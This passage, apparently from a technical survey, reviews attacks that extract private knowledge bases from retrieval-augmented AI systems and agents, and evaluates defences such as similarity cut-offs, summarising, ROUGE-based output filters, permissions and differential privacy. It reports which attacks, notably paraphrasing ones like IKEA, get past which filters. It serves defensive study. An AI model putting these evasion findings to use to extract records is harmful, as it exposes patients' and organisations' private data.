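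Yao and colleagues recommend defences that look at behaviour over time, particularly query provenance analysis, which would trace how queries connect to one another. They leave testing it to later research.

### Cut-offs, summaries and output filters

Other defences reduce what a query yields after it has passed the input filters. A minimum-similarity cut-off drops records that match the question poorly, even if they rank in the top k. Qi and colleagues measured its effect on retrieval efficiency, averaged over four datasets.

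| Attack | No cut-off | With cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| RandomText | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| RandomEmb | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The cut-off roughly halved the efficiency of attacks whose queries don't resemble real questions. IKEA's efficiency rose, but a cut-off can raise efficiency without helping the attacker find more records, because it reduces the total number fetched. For example, a query that returns one new record and two repeats has an efficiency of one third. Removing the repeats raises the efficiency to 1, although the attacker still gets only one new record. A test of a cut-off should therefore report coverage or the number of distinct records.

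Qi and colleagues also varied the cut-off. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, the random attacks and DGEA lost much of their efficiency, while CopyBreak and IKEA lost less. At 0.5 and above, nearly every attack fell close to zero. Recall, the share of relevant records that the search still returns, dropped sharply between 0.3 and 0.7. Qi and colleagues measured this loss of recall but not how much worse the answers became. IKEA's questions look like those of ordinary users, so a cut-off high enough to stop IKEA probably also excludes records needed to answer many ordinary questions.

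Summarising works at the next stage, by telling the model to condense the search results and keep only what the question needs. It cut the share of retrieved wording that appeared in DGEA's answers from 99.0% to 12.9% on a Vietnamese medical dataset and from 53.4% to 20.8% on a Chinese one. Retrieval efficiency stayed about the same in both cases, so measuring only coverage at retrieval would miss this effect. Summaries mainly protect wording, and a summary of a patient's record can still contain the diagnosis.

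Output filters block answers that copy too much from the retrieved records. Wang and colleagues blocked any answer whose ROUGE-L score against a retrieved record reached 0.5. DGEA's efficiency on the medical dialogues fell from 0.41 to 0.04, but IKEA's fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, because the answers it elicits paraphrase the records. Zang and colleagues found that a similar filter reduced ToolSiphon's coverage, especially on the medical consultations, but did not stop the leakage.

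Wang and colleagues also replaced some of the retrieved documents with unrelated ones. With 10% replaced, IKEA's efficiency on the Pokémon entries fell from 0.61 to 0.13, but the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.94 to zero. Such a small replacement should not ruin every answer, so something else may have gone wrong in the test. IKEA's efficiency was also higher with half of the documents replaced (0.22) than with a tenth, so the results are poor evidence for or against this defence.

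Some measures that sound protective raise the yield. Operators rewrite questions partly to remove hostile instructions, but in the tests by Yao and colleagues, the rewriting that helped RAG-Thief also raised RAGCrawler's average coverage from 69.0% to 74.1% (N = 1,000, k = 10, B = 1,000). This was probably because the rewritten questions were clearer and the search matched them better. A smaller retrieval depth lowers the yield, but it also gives the model less material for ordinary answers.

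### Permissions limit every budget

Restricting permissions is the simplest way to lower the maximum share of a source that an attacker can extract. In ToolSiphon's test with membership tiers, the lowest tier could see half of each source, so an attacker on that tier could not extract more than 50% at any query budget. If the attack reached its average coverage of permitted records, it would have recovered about a third of the source in 200 queries.

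The limit held because the tool's backend enforced it before each search, so no question from the user or argument from the model could change the result. A system prompt rule to withhold certain records doesn't guarantee this, because the model receives the records and has to follow the rule every time.

Permissions also make additional accounts less useful. Ten accounts with the same access can reach no more data than one. Accounts with different access still help, since an attacker with one login in sales and another in support could combine what each department sees.

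Permissions don't protect records that the user is allowed to read, so they work much better in a hospital where each clinician needs a few patients' files than in a support portal where every customer may read every article.

As the first section noted, 56.2% of 4,626 knowledge tools had no documented control below the level of the whole tool. The share was 65.3% for servers built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, 57.6% for ordinary web interfaces, and 36.2% for tools from LlamaIndex, a software library for connecting models to data. If an organisation uses a tool without such controls and adds none of its own, an attacker may be able to extract the whole source.

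### How differential privacy counts queries

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence what a system outputs. Let D and D′ be two versions of a source that differ in one record. A system M that adds randomness to its answers is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

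Here ε is the privacy loss and δ is a small probability that the limit fails. Suppose an attacker thinks a patient's record is equally likely to be in the source or not. Ignoring δ, one answer with ε = 0.1 can raise the attacker's odds that the record is there from 1 to at most 1.105, a probability of 52.5%.

The losses add up over queries. Under simple addition, T answers with a loss of ε each cost Tε in total. A tighter limit, known as advanced composition, uses the fact that some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, so their effects partly cancel:

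$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)} + T\varepsilon\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

The table uses a loss of 0.1 per query and a failure probability of 0.00001.

| Queries | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

Both limits are valid, so an operator can use whichever is lower. Advanced composition gives the lower limit from the 29th query onward. A loss of 20 would let the attacker's odds rise to 485 million to one, and a loss of 8.9 would let them rise to about 7,000 to one. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn far less, but limits this high guarantee very little protection.

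A limit on total privacy loss therefore works like a query cap. If the limit is 10 and each query uses 0.1, simple addition allows 100 queries and advanced composition allows 241. Once the limit is reached, the system must stop answering from the source or give up the privacy guarantee.

### Why a little noise is not enough

An agent can leak private data even if it gives only slightly noisy totals, such as roughly how many customers made a certain complaint. Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed this in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, using a model in which each of n people has one private bit, 0 or 1. The attacker names any group and receives the number of 1s in it, with an error of at most E.

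Suppose the attacker has asked about every possible group and finds a candidate database whose totals all lie within E of the answers. Consider the people whose true bit is 1 but whose candidate bit is 0. This group's true total is its size, and its candidate total is zero. Both totals lie within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to the people with the opposite error, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and answers off by at most 25, the attacker gets at least 900 bits right.

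Asking about every group would take 2^1,000 queries, so this version is purely theoretical. Dinur and Nissim's main result is that a practical attack also exists when the errors are much smaller than the square root of n (about 32 for 1,000 people). An attacker can then rebuild almost the whole database from only moderately more than n random questions.

They also found that noise of roughly the square root of T is enough against an attacker limited to T steps, or about 14 for 200 queries. A query cap can therefore reduce the noise needed for privacy, which is a reason to use both.

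### Private answers to many questions

Early private RAG systems protected one answer at a time. *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on releasing similarity scores privately, points out that when an operator applies such a system to each query separately, a privacy loss of about 10 per query adds up to about 1,000 over 100 queries.

*Private-RAG* (2025) covers a series of questions. With a total privacy loss of 10 for 100 questions, its methods gave better answers than a model without retrieval in tests with three language models. Some benefit from the private documents therefore survives the noise, though beating a model with no documents is a weak test.

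*ScoreShield* describes how a system can limit total privacy loss by giving each record its own privacy allowance. The system stops using a record once its allowance is used up. Records that no question touches keep their full allowance.

Per-record allowances can worsen answers for everyone who uses the source. Suppose each record has an allowance of 10 and uses 1 each time the search returns it. With N = 1,000 records and k = 10 returned per search, the source can support at most 1,000 answers in total. Popular records would use up their allowances much sooner, so the most common questions would be the first to get worse answers. The operator also has to count all users' queries together, because separate allowances for each user would let an attacker with several accounts use each one in full.

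The operator can instead create a private synthetic copy of the source once and let the agent search only the copy. Further queries then cause no additional privacy loss, because the agent never returns to the originals. This limits what can be revealed about a single record, whatever the query budget. The copy also leaves out details that belong to only one record, so it could suit general medical advice but not a search for one customer's contract.

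Some systems apply differential privacy only to the search. Wang and colleagues tested one that replaces the fixed k with a random similarity threshold, with ε = 0.5. IKEA's retrieval efficiency fell from 0.93 to 0.55 on the medical dialogues, from 0.85 to 0.75 on the Harry Potter questions, and from 0.75 to 0.55 on the Pokémon entries. The search returned 10% to 21% fewer documents on average, which may harm ordinary answers.

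The noise in the search affected which documents the model received, but the model could still repeat their text. The text RAG-Thief recovered from the Pokémon entries had an average ROUGE-L of 0.99 with this defence and 0.94 without it. A privacy budget (ε) for the search alone does not limit what the answers reveal. If each query uses an ε of 0.5, simply adding these up gives a total of 100 for 200 queries.

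Zhang's (2026) survey of privacy accounting in RAG, *From One Query to Many*, warns that a privacy guarantee for one response does not cover a series of responses. The same ε can also mean different things in different systems, depending on whether the guarantee protects a document or a person, how many queries it covers, and which outputs the attacker can see. For example, if one patient has five documents in a source, a guarantee for each document protects the patient less than the stated ε suggests.

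Even a sound differential privacy guarantee hides only what is particular to one record, such as a patient's diagnosis. A competitor could still learn what many records have in common, such as the general advice that recurs across a collection of medical consultations.
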